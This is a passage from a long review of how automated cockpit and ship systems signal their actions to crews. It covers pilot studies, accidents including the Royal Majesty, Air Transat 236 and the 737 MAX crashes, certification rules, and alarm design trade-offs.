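Sarter and Woods then studied the A320, because earlier research, including their own, had covered only older glass cockpits with a similar design philosophy. The A320's automation had more autonomy and authority, and it removed some physical cues. The thrust levers stay still while the automatic system changes the power, and the two sidesticks do not move together. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, collected accounts of automation surprises from A320 pilots and asked them how they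 monitored the aircraft and what they thought of these flight controls.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, later had pilots fly a full-mission simulation of an A320 flight. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the more advanced aircraft. Pilots also appeared to intervene late, or not at all, more often when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought that higher autonomy and closer links between the parts of the system might be responsible.

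This agrees with their earlier argument that autonomous equipment leads to errors of omission, though their wording is rightly cautious. The experiment used one type of aircraft, so any increase has to be inferred by comparison with other studies, which had different pilots and tasks. The A320 also differs from a 737 in its modes, displays and controls. If its pilots intervene later, the fact that the thrust levers don't move could be part of the reason, but so could almost any other difference between the cockpits. Isolating the effect of the levers would require a simulator experiment in which they moved in half of the flights and everything else stayed the same.

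### Where pilots look

These experiments recorded what pilots did, so one has to guess what they saw. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) also recorded eye movements in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with many awkward events for the automation. They looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. At other times they looked at the indications without working out what they meant for the aircraft.

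The pilots in these recordings were experienced, and they looked first at the information that shows whether the aircraft is safe at that moment. This weakens the case for blaming operator error and saying that pilots should look at the annunciator more often. Olson describes the same habit as an expectation-based strategy, in which pilots check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they asked, instead of scanning all the instruments. This saves effort and works until the system does something they did not ask for. In some flight management systems, for example, changing the landing runway deletes all the altitude limits the crew entered for the descent. Pilots do not expect this, so they often neither check for it nor notice it.

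Operators can also miss an error when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which pilots opened the one page of the flight management computer that would have revealed an error, and nearly a quarter of them still missed it. He blames a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. A signal that only drew attention to the page would not have helped these pilots, because they had already opened it.

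In a hypothetical case where 60% of crews notice a harmful mode change, 75% of those understand it, and 80% of those who understand it recover in time, 36% of all crews recover. An alert that every crew noticed would improve only the first stage. It would raise recovery to 60%, provided the crews that needed the alert understood the situation as well as those that noticed without it, and the other 40% would still fail. No single experiment here measures all three stages of noticing, understanding and recovery.

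### Signals that do not need a glance

The eye-tracking results support Woods and Sarter's doubts about small adjustments to the mode annunciator, since a clearer annunciation doesn't help a pilot who isn't looking at it. Sarter and her students therefore tried signals that pilots can notice while looking elsewhere.

*Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared three ways of indicating unexpected changes in an automated cockpit system. Pilots flew a simulator while doing other visual tasks. One group had the usual visual annunciations, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. The two groups with the vibration detected more of the uncommanded mode changes, and responded faster, than the group with only visual annunciations. The vibration did not interfere with the other tasks and was no less effective when pilots were doing them.

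*Peripheral Visual Feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) took a similar approach with vision. People read text poorly in their peripheral vision but are good at noticing movement and sudden changes there. The study compared the existing annunciations with two displays designed to attract attention in peripheral vision. Pilots detected more uncommanded changes, and detected them faster, with either new display. Neither display interfered with the other visual tasks more than the existing annunciations did.

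These experiments test the theory directly because the automation did the same things in every condition and only the signal differed. Missing feedback must therefore account for at least some of the failures to notice. If inattentive pilots were the only cause, moving the signal from the eye to the wrist would not be expected to help so much. The results also weaken the objection to Norman's talkative autopilot that any new message would have to compete for the same attention as the old ones, since a vibration competes less, at least when it is the only vibration.

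But a vibration on the wrist tells the pilot only that something has changed. The A320 at Bangalore went into open descent after its pilot selected a lower altitude, and the pilot could easily have taken a buzz at that moment as confirmation of the new selection. The pilot would still have had to look at the panel, read the abbreviation, and remember that open descent puts the engines at idle. Sklar, Nikolic and Sarter measured detection and response times, so their results provide little evidence about whether pilots would take those further steps. Endsley and Kiris came closer to testing recovery, but they varied how much control people kept, not the signal.

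Pilots' expectations are harder to control for. De Boer and Hurts found that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year, which is too few for experimenters to wait for, so they stage them. A pilot in a signalling experiment soon learns that mode changes will occur and that responding to them is part of the job. This probably improves detection with every kind of signal, but it may help annunciator signals most, because a pilot who expects changes will look at the annunciator more often than one in the sixth hour of an ordinary flight. If so, the experiments understate the benefit of signals that pilots can notice without looking at the annunciator.

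Experimenters could surprise each pilot only once, as Johnson and Pritchett did, but they would then need many more pilots. Suppose that seven of ten pilots notice the change on the old display, and all of another ten notice it on a new display. By a standard statistical test, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the two displays were equally good. Researchers with only 20 airline pilots therefore have to choose between surprising each one once, which gives an uncertain answer, and surprising them repeatedly, which gives a clear answer but only about pilots who are no longer surprised.

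A new signal that captures attention in an afternoon's experiment might also be easy to ignore after a month of flying, because crews expect most mode changes. If pilots felt a vibration for 20 changes on every flight, and one flight in 500 included an important change that they had missed, they would feel 10,000 vibrations for each useful one. Limiting the vibrations to uncommanded changes would help, but many of those are routine too, such as levelling off at the selected altitude. Testing whether pilots start to ignore the signals would take weeks of flying with the equipment, which a laboratory session cannot reproduce.

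### Showing the limits continuously

A continuous display suits Norman's original cases better than a one-off cue, because they involved a correction that grew slowly towards a limit. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee (2007) tested such a display for cars in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep a safe distance from the car in front. It can brake only so hard, and heavy rain can degrade its sensors, so the driver has to take over when it reaches these limits. Seppelt and Lee's graphic changed shape with the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed, which let the driver see how near the system was to its limits.

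Drivers in a simulator used the cruise control more appropriately when they had this display. They switched it off before conditions became unsuitable for it. When the car in front braked harder than the system could manage, they braked faster and more consistently, and avoided collisions. Seppelt and Lee presented the display as an alternative to the usual approach of sounding a warning when a crash is imminent.

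This experiment comes as close as any of these to testing Norman's proposal, and unlike the cockpit studies, it measured what people did after they noticed. A driver who watches the margin shrink needs no separate explanation of the cause. The result also resolves part of Norman's later doubt about whether information is enough for people with little to do, although drivers in an experiment know they are being watched and have been driving for minutes rather than months.

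The success does not carry over easily to mode changes. The distance between two cars changes continuously, so a display can show drivers where it is heading. A mode changes in an instant, as it did at Bangalore, so a comparable cockpit display would have to show where the current mode was about to take the aircraft, like the picture of the vertical path that Woods and Sarter wanted.

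## Later accidents and the certification rules on feedback

Unlike pilots in an experiment, crews in an accident are genuinely surprised, but nobody controls the conditions, and investigators have to reconstruct what the crew saw. To compare accidents fairly, one can ask what the automation measured in each, what it signalled, what the crew could have seen, and whether a better signal alone would have changed the outcome.

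### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where her officers thought she was. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about an hour after departure, when the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed and ignores sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 34 hours. An east-north-easterly wind of 16 knots could push the ship off course at about a third of a knot, which is hard to notice from the bridge but adds up to 8 miles a day.

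The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and then showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. It also had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had not connected. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because the autopilot's designers expected a failed receiver to send blank data.

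The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings and were wrong by the same amount, so the alarm did not sound.

As at Bangalore, Norman's remedy would have failed, because the autopilot had no growing correction to report. Its data showed the ship on track, so it needed an independent measurement to detect the error. The ship had a second receiver, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that an alarm comparing the positions from the two receivers might have prevented the accident.

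The ship's earlier losses of satellite signal, which lasted a few minutes, provide a rough comparison. The map on the radar screen jumped about, the position alarm usually sounded, and the officers changed the steering mode until the signal returned. They coped with these conspicuous failures within minutes, but missed the inconspicuous one for more than a day. They had probably also learned to take the alarm's silence as proof that the position was good.

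Some of the officers' conduct has little to do with feedback. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without confirming it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He did nothing when lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The depth alarm was also still at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual 3 metres, it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

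The second officer explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so even his false report depended partly on the faulty position. A loud alarm an hour out of Bermuda that somebody had to silence would very probably have prevented the grounding.

### Air Transat 236

On 24 August 2001 a fuel pipe cracked in the right engine of an Air Transat Airbus A330 that was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. The aircraft ran out of fuel, and the captain glided it for 19 minutes to a landing at Lajes in the Azores. The official Portuguese account is GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004).

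The A330 carries some fuel in its tail, which a computer moves forward when the wing tanks run low or the aircraft's balance requires it. If one wing becomes more than 500 kg heavier during a transfer, the computer sends fuel only to the lighter side. As the leak drained the right wing, the computer sent 3.5 tonnes of fuel from the tail to that wing. This kept the fuel in the two wings closer to equal, and an imbalance between them was the only thing that would trigger an advisory to the crew.

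The losses in this table are the fuel missing after allowing for normal consumption of about 5.2 tonnes an hour.

| Time | Fuel on board (tonnes) | Lost (tonnes) | New indication in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | 23.7 | 0 | none |
| 04:58 | 21.4 | 0.6 | a green "transfer" memo, which had appeared for two minutes |
| 05:11 | 18.7 | 2.1 | the same memo, which now stayed for 19 minutes |
| 05:30 | 13.2 | 6.0 | one letter added to the memo, to show that the transfer was complete |
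| 05:33 | 12.3 | 6.6 | a pulsing white advisory for a fuel imbalance |

GPIAA gives two figures for how long the transfers delayed the advisory, about 25 minutes in a footnote and about 15 in its analysis. The fuel data support the shorter one, because at about 05:16 the loss reached the 3 tonnes needed to trigger the advisory. But the aircraft's own data could have revealed the leak earlier still, since they included how much fuel it had started with, how much the engines had burned and how much remained. An alarm for one missing tonne would have sounded soon after 05:00, half an hour before the advisory. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reported that the investigators called for an alarm of this kind.

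The signal that the crew did get indicated a fuel imbalance, not the leak that was causing it. The captain responded from memory by opening a valve that let fuel from the left wing's tanks flow to the right engine, and so to the leak. The printed checklist warned against opening the valve if a leak was possible. GPIAA calculated that if the crew had left the valve closed, the aircraft would have reached Lajes with 3.9 tonnes of fuel and the left engine running.

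Norman's diagnosis does not fully fit this accident, partly because the crew noticed an early, puzzling sign and it did not help them. Fuel flowing towards the leak had cooled the engine oil, so the oil readings looked odd from about 05:00. Norman had argued that an early remark, even a puzzled one, is worth more than a correct diagnosis later. Here the odd readings kept the pilots busy with manuals and calls to their maintenance centre while the fuel ran out.

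The crew also disbelieved the fuel figures once they saw them. No one could see a leak in the dark, and the loss seemed impossibly large, so they suspected a computer fault until after the right engine had stopped. They might have disbelieved a leak alarm too, but they suspected the computer partly because no alarm had sounded.

Other crews had faced similar signals. In June 1997 a Virgin A340 crew found a large fuel difference between the wings, compared the fuel used with the fuel remaining, concluded there was a leak and returned safely to London after losing 20 tonnes. In August 1997 an Air France A320 crew opened the valve, as the Air Transat crew later would, and landed with one engine stopped. Airbus responded with a leak checklist and the printed caution, but it did not add leaks to A330 training, and in 2001 no A330 had a leak alarm.

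### The two 737 MAX accidents

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to lower the nose if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a single faulty sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time and could start again after a five-second pause. The two crashes killed 346 people.

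MCAS gave no signal of its own, and pilots did not know it existed before the first crash because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on about 80% of the fleet. On both flights, however, the false sensor reading also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Wheels beside the pilots' knees turned whenever the stabiliser moved. The crews had plenty of data, but nothing directed them to the cause, which is what Woods means by silence.

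The evening before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With an extra pilot on the flight deck, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, still unaware of MCAS. The captain of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived. A message that an automatic function was moving the stabiliser, with instructions for stopping it, might have saved Flight 610.

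Information would have helped the Ethiopian crew less. Boeing had already told pilots how to respond, and the crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor. They then had to move the stabiliser by hand, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power and MCAS acted again. The engines were still at take-off thrust, which increased the speed and the forces. US investigators held that a crew following existing procedures could have recovered, but these pilots had no easy way to correct the problem even though they knew what it was.

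Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also made the alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree work on every aircraft, but most of the changes gave the automation better data and less authority.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

A Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. Of these accidents, it most resembles China Airlines 006, in which the autopilot compensated for a failed engine until it no longer could. But on the Sriwijaya flight both engines were running, and the automation itself created the uneven thrust. FlightGlobal reports that when the autothrottle commanded less power, the right thrust lever did not move back, so only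 the left engine slowed.

The aircraft had a monitor for this fault. It detected uneven thrust from the position of the spoilers, wing panels that help the aircraft roll, and could then disengage the autothrottle. The investigators believed that a false spoiler signal had stopped it from acting. As on the *Royal Majesty*, the check depended on data that could go wrong without anyone noticing.

The autopilot disengaged at about 10,700 feet and the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left, according to AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022). A spoken "bank angle" warning sounded at 37 degrees, and the flight recorder stopped less than 30 seconds later. The thrust levers, which sit between the pilots, had been moving apart for some time. The official report, quoted in Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash*, concluded that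 the pilots had "sufficient time to monitor" this.

The crew could also see the control wheel, but it may have misled them. The autopilot had turned the wheel to the right to counter the pull to the left. The crew had asked for a right turn, and the Indonesian investigators thought the pilots might have taken the wheel's position to mean that the aircraft was banking right, and so corrected in the wrong direction. In the fuel leak Norman described, a tilted wheel gave the captain a clue to the problem. The same cue can mislead a crew that has a different explanation for it, so a useful message would have to give the reason for the correction as well as its size.

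An ordinary repair would also have prevented the accident, whatever the displays showed. Maintenance logs recorded 65 unresolved problems with the autothrottle since 2013. Little is known about what the pilots noticed. Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* notes that the investigators found the situation in the cockpit hard to analyse because the captain's voice was not on the recording.

### What accident reports cannot show

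In each of these accidents, automatic equipment hid or obscured something the crew needed to know, and a better signal would probably have helped in all but the Ethiopian case. This is a narrower claim than "silence causes accidents". These are also famous accidents that researchers chose as examples of poor feedback, so they were bound to fit the claim fairly well.

The investigators also drew on the theory. GPIAA used Woods and Sarter's concept of "observability" to explain the Air Transat crew's difficulty, and the NTSB cited Wiener and Curry on crews who come to rely on a backup alarm. Investigators who know these ideas will look for examples of them. The times and fuel quantities on a flight recorder are better evidence, because they do not depend on what the investigators had read.

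Witness testimony after an accident is weaker evidence. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had compared the positions from the two receivers and found them about a mile apart. Yet the buoy he passed at 19:20 was 15 miles from the one he took it for, and the receiver that used land-based stations was accurate. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been cross-checking properly.

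Hindsight also makes missed cues look more obvious than they were, as Woods and Sarter warned. The chief officer was misled by an echo that, by coincidence, appeared when and where he expected the right buoy, so he had evidence that he was on course.

The larger gap is that we don't know how often crews handle such failures safely. GPIAA found at least 25 fuel leaks in flight since 1994. Investigators had looked into few of them, because the technical cause was clear, and had seldom examined what the crews did. Before Air Transat 236, no recorded leak had emptied an airliner's tanks. Most crews evidently coped or had small leaks, so an account of Air Transat alone would wrongly make a leak without an alarm look almost certain to end in disaster.

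Silent compensation is harder to count because nobody reports it when it does no harm. An autopilot may hold a wing up for twenty minutes until the fuel evens out, and the crew may never know. Suppose this happens on 100,000 flights a year and two of them end in accidents. Investigators will find silent compensation in both. If an alert would prevent one of the two, crews would get 100,000 alerts a year, many of them while they were busy and had no problem. The alert may still be worth having, but judging that requires knowing how often silent compensation occurs, which accident reports don't include. Airlines could estimate this from the flight data they already collect by counting how often an autopilot holds a large correction for more than, say, half a minute.

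The same difficulty occurs in software engineering. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched a public collection of more than 10,000 software failure reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". She found 459 matching reports and analysed 189 of them. People had to step in to resolve 75% of these 189 incidents. Automation detected some problems, contributed to others, and sometimes hindered the repair.

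The 75% covers only failures that somebody thought worth writing up. When software restarts a crashed program and no customer notices, usually nobody writes a report. If automatic systems had also fixed 9,811 faults that nobody recorded, people would have stepped in on about 1.4% of the total. Her figure shows that software teams still need people who can take over, but not how often, or whether poor feedback made those people's work harder.

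### What the regulators require

Regulators have had to act on this kind of evidence. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its crew accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft climbs away from the runway. The pilots pushed the control column to keep descending, but the autopilot, which one of them had engaged, responded by moving the stabiliser to raise the nose. In any other mode, their push would have disconnected the autopilot. European certification rules excluded go-around mode from this feature so that a pilot couldn't accidentally interrupt an automatic climb in fog. The exclusion made the automation harder to direct and contributed to the accident. Europe dropped the requirement in March 1996.

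The crash led the FAA to set up a human factors team, which reported in 1996. David Learmount wrote in *Flight International* that the team described 24 accidents or serious incidents and found no single solution. Like Woods and Sarter, the team observed that crews tended to discover surprises from the aircraft's movements, and took this as a sign that feedback "may be inadequate". Crews could also miss those movements. In 1991 an Evergreen Boeing 747 rolled so slowly at night that the crew noticed only after the bank had passed 90 degrees. The team also complained that economic pressure discouraged safety changes without "a strong tie to an accident". Regulators who require such a tie will learn little from flights on which crews coped.

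Two US rules for large airliners now cover much of what concerned the team. The FAA rewrote 14 CFR 25.1329, on autopilots, autothrottles and related guidance, in 2006. The rule requires the equipment to show the current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and any change or reversion from one mode to another. The position of a switch does not count as an indication. Disconnecting the autopilot must trigger a warning that pilots can both see and hear, and normally must not disturb the flight path more than slightly, which limits bumpy transfers of control. A pilot pushing against the autopilot, as happened at Nagoya, must not create a potential hazard.

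The FAA's advisory material for this rule comes closest to what Norman proposed. It uses the nickname "bark before bite" in describing autopilots that worked at the limit of their authority for long periods without their crews knowing, and then disengaged. It recommends an alert before taking over would demand exceptional skill from the pilot. An autopilot built to this advice should have alerted the crew of China Airlines 006 while they could still prevent the upset. But the advice is one acceptable way to satisfy the rule, and a manufacturer may propose another. The recommended alert also comes when trouble is close, whereas Norman's talkative first officer would have mentioned the growing correction much earlier.

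The other rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, took effect in 2013 and covers all equipment that pilots use from their seats. The European version, CS 25.1302, dates from 2007 and is almost the same, and Europe's autopilot rule also closely matches the American one. Under 25.1302:

- Equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" wherever its behaviour matters to the flight.
- Pilots must be able to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task.
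- Where safety requires it, controls and displays must make pilots aware of the effects of their own actions on the aircraft and its systems.
- As far as practicable, the design must help pilots to manage the errors that one can reasonably expect them to make.

These provisions correspond closely to what Woods asked for, except that the one on awareness refers to the effects of the crew's actions. In the A330, the 737 MAX and the 737-500, the crews needed to know what the equipment had done by itself. A regulator could try to cover these automatic actions under "predictable", but an automatic function may behave exactly as its manual describes without indicating that it has started, as the Air Transat fuel computer did.

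The rules also apply mainly to new designs. A manufacturer that modifies an old type can often keep the older requirements for the parts it leaves alone. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, before the US version of 25.1302 took effect, and the 737-500 was designed in the 1980s. The autopilot rule did not cover MCAS, which was part of the flight controls. An older rule on such systems, 14 CFR 25.672, already required a clear warning, noticeable without the pilot having to watch for it, of any failure that could be unsafe if the pilot did not know of it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the effect of an MCAS malfunction and counter it within seconds, but it had not tested this with the stick shaker and the other alerts going off at the same time.

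Ships had less protection. When the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, no international performance standard existed for integrated bridges like its own. A draft reached the International Maritime Organization only in July 1996. The NTSB asked for alarms that sound until someone silences them, comparison between independent position receivers, and a systematic analysis of how each installation could fail.

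A manufacturer must show the regulator that trained pilots can use its equipment safely, but neither aviation rule sets a maximum size for hidden corrections, a minimum warning time for the crew, or a maximum number of alerts.

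## How much an automatic system should say, and how

The regulations leave these choices to designers. Norman and Woods wanted automatic equipment to communicate more, but other designers have worked to make the flight deck quieter, for good reasons.

### The case for quiet

Engineers usually add an alarm with one fault in mind, but a serious fault disturbs many measurements at once, and each can set off its own alarm. Stanton and colleagues' *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* gives a figure of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major nuclear incident. Even at the lower rate, an operator has just over a second for each. Some alarms also switch on and off repeatedly. Operators tend to acknowledge these before finding out where they come from, and some panels then make it hard to tell which alarm came last.

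People who hear many false alarms learn to respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Robert Sorkin, who studied alarms, titled a 1989 article "Why are people turning off our alarms?" Alarms that people heed also interrupt their work, and Woods argued in the 1990s that an uninformative signal makes them stop just to find out whether they needed to. In the Everglades crash, both pilots were preoccupied with one unlit bulb.

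Airbus addresses this with a "dark, quiet cockpit", which its *A330neo cockpit* (2021) describes as a standard feature. Lights on the overhead panel come on only where the crew need to act. Airbus training slides (2017) explain that the aircraft is ready to fly if no white lights are showing. FlightGlobal's *Airbus cockpit/control milestones* associates the design with the A300s that Garuda Indonesian Airlines received in 1982, which two pilots flew without a flight engineer. Airbus also ranks alerts by severity and suppresses some of them during certain phases of flight.

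A flight engineer had time to read a panel of gauges, but a crew of two pilots has much less. If the lights are normally off, the pilots can check the panel at a glance, and a single lit button stands out. In this respect the dark panel gives very good feedback.

However, a dark panel means only that nothing has crossed a limit the designers chose to monitor. Air Transat's A330 lost about six tonnes of fuel while its crew saw nothing about fuel except a green memo. An autopilot that is applying more and more correction is not faulty, and the crew do not have to act until it nears its limit. A light that comes on only when action is required would therefore not show the growing correction that Norman wanted crews to hear about.

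Developers sometimes receive the more general advice to build systems that people barely notice. This is wrong for an autopilot, because a pilot may have to take over from it within seconds, but it is sensible for a yaw damper, which does a job no pilot would take over.

Norman and Woods both accepted much of the case for quiet automation. Norman called the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people, and wrote that the feedback systems of his day tended to irritate as much as they informed. Woods and Sarter warned against voice alerts that talk too much and against loud warnings during a difficult situation, which might make a crew respond "silence that thing!" They thought even a sound for every automatic trim movement would probably be too much, since most are routine. They wanted a signal when the automation was having trouble or taking extreme action, but such a signal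 is hard to design.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

The usual solution is an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a set value. Woods and Sarter objected that designers often choose values that make the alarm sound too early or too late. The controller with 20 units of authority shows why. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a slow leak requires half a unit more correction every minute, so the controller reaches its limit after 40 minutes. There are also gusts, which push in both directions and demand up to 12 units for no more than ten seconds at a time.

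If the alarm sounds at 10 units, it gives 20 minutes' warning of the leak, but it also sounds on gusty days when nothing is wrong. If it sounds at 16 units, gusts alone never set it off, but on a calm day it gives only 8 minutes' warning. On a gusty day with a leak, a 12-unit gust could set it off after 8 minutes, when the leak needs the other 4 units. But the alarm would stop when the gust passed, and the crew could reasonably ignore it.

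A better rule uses the average correction over the previous ten minutes and alerts the crew when it reaches 4 units. For a steadily growing leak, this average equals the correction five minutes earlier, so it reaches 4 units at minute 13, when the actual correction is 6.5. That leaves the crew 27 minutes. A ten-second gust of 12 units changes the average by only 0.2, and an equal gust in the other direction cancels that change.

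The averaging rule is too slow for a sudden fault, though. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot took a little over two and a half minutes to reach its limit. Suppose a similar fault takes the controller from zero to 20 units in two and a half minutes.

| Alert when | Gusts, no fault | Warning of slow leak, calm air | Warning of fast fault, calm air |
|---|---|---|---|
| correction reaches 10 | false alarms | 20 minutes | 1 minute 15 seconds |
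| correction reaches 16 | no alarm | 8 minutes | 30 seconds |
| ten-minute average reaches 4 | no alarm | 27 minutes | none, because the alert comes 45 seconds after the limit |

A designer could combine two alarms, one based on the average to catch slow faults and one that sounds when any correction stays above 10 units for 15 seconds. Gusts would be too short to set off the second alarm, which would still give a minute's warning of the fast fault.

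Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish between a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells real events from harmless ones, and its threshold, which sets the balance between missed events and false alerts. Raising the threshold from 10 to 16 only trades false alerts for later warnings. Taking duration into account improves sensitivity, because a leak lasts longer than a gust. Designers can therefore give crews earlier warnings without more false alerts if they can find something that distinguishes a fault from ordinary conditions.

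### Showing effort and the distance to the limit

Alarms need not be the only way to tell crews how hard the automation is working. Woods and Sarter wanted displays and warnings to show when the automation is having trouble, for instance in turbulence, and when it is nearing the limit of its authority. They also wanted crews to see when two parties are competing for the same control surface.

A simple display for the 20-unit controller would be a bar beside the main flight instruments, with the limit marked at each end. The bar would grow to the left or right with the average correction over the last half minute, so that gusts barely moved it. A number under it would give the time left before the limit at the present rate. After 13 minutes of the leak, about a third of the bar would be full and the number would read 27 minutes. After 30 minutes it would be three-quarters full, with 10 minutes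 left. On a normal flight the bar would stay almost empty, so it would add little clutter and no noise.

At 10:13:10 on Flight 006, when the attitude indicator still showed nothing alarming, a bar like this would have been almost seven-eighths full. The captain might have missed it anyway, as he later missed the bank. But the bar has an advantage over the tilted control wheel because its limits are marked and it would sit among the instruments he was already reading. Seppelt and Lee's display for cruise control used the same principle.

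The designer must also decide what counts as normal. A correction of 7 units might be ordinary when landing in a crosswind but strange in calm air at cruising altitude. Woods and Sarter asked how a designer could define "extreme" for each situation, but offered no formula. The display could compare the correction with those on previous flights in the same phase and similar winds, and mark the usual range on the bar. In calm cruise, the crew could then see that 7 units was within the controller's ability but well outside the usual range.

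Airbus tells pilots that automation may disengage outside its limits, with a proper caution "before or at disconnection". A caution at disconnection comes when the crew already has to deal with the problem, whereas the bar could give them half an hour to prepare.

### Alerts in stages

Rather than a single alarm, Woods and Sarter preferred feedback that escalates gradually, in level or kind, as the trouble grows. The controller's messages could depend on how much time is left.

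| Minute | Correction | Time left | Message to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.5 units | 27 minutes | a line of text without sound, giving the direction of the correction |
| 25 | 12.5 units | 15 minutes | a soft chime, and text giving the size of the correction and the time left |
| 35 | 17.5 units | 5 minutes | a loud tone, and an instruction to hold the controls and prepare to take over |

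Alerting in stages reduces the conflict between early warnings and false alarms. A line of silent text takes little of the crew's attention, so designers can show it early, even if most of the conditions it reports turn out to be harmless. The loud tone sounds in only a few cases, so crews have less reason to distrust it. The text at minute 13 corresponds to the remark of Norman's first officer, and the loud tone corresponds to the FAA's "bark before bite" alert.

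If alert stages are set at fixed levels of correction, a fast fault would pass through them so quickly that the crew might get three messages in a minute. If the stages instead depend on the time left before the controller reaches its limit, a fault that will take it there in two and a half minutes triggers the loud tone immediately.

Some messages can wait until the crew are less busy, which is why aircraft suppress alerts in certain phases of flight. A one-minute delay during take-off uses less than 4% of the time available if 27 minutes remain, but 40% if two and a half minutes remain. A designer could therefore delay a message only when the delay would be a small part of the remaining time. Woods and Sarter recommended building prototypes and using data on crew performance to adjust how noticeable each signal is, when it appears and how much detail it gives.

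### Likelihood alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, whether the evidence for a fault is strong or weak. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed likelihood alarms, which also indicate how likely a fault is. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while deciding whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the likelihood information could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

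On a flight deck, a low-likelihood alert could be a line of amber text that a pilot reads when convenient, and a high-likelihood alert a red message with a tone. The colour depends on how likely the trouble is to be real, unlike the stages in the previous example, which depend on how soon it will arrive. A fault that is probably real but an hour away would justify red text but perhaps no tone.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested how people use such levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students ordered supplies while an imperfect detector checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. Three versions of the detector each raised 68 alerts, using one, two and three colours respectively. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not check the alerts.

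| Version | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | red 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | red 88%, yellow 29% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow |
| Three colours | red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. They missed about as many faulty containers as before. With three colours they ignored almost every yellow alert, although about six of the 34 containers that triggered one were faulty.

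This was partly a result of the payment scheme, which penalised a missed fault and a needless repair equally, so it made sense to act only on alerts that were more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty for a missed fault were ten times that for a needless repair, people should act on any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being real, which includes the yellow ones. The experiment does not show whether people would do so.

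By ignoring yellow alerts, the students had in effect turned the three-colour detector into an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey then compared such an alarm with the other versions in a similar experiment with 60 students. People missed the fewest faults with the high-threshold alarm, even though it overlooked more of them itself, apparently because they took its rarer alerts more seriously. This is some of the best evidence for quiet equipment, since it shows that an alarm that sounds less often can lead people to catch more problems.

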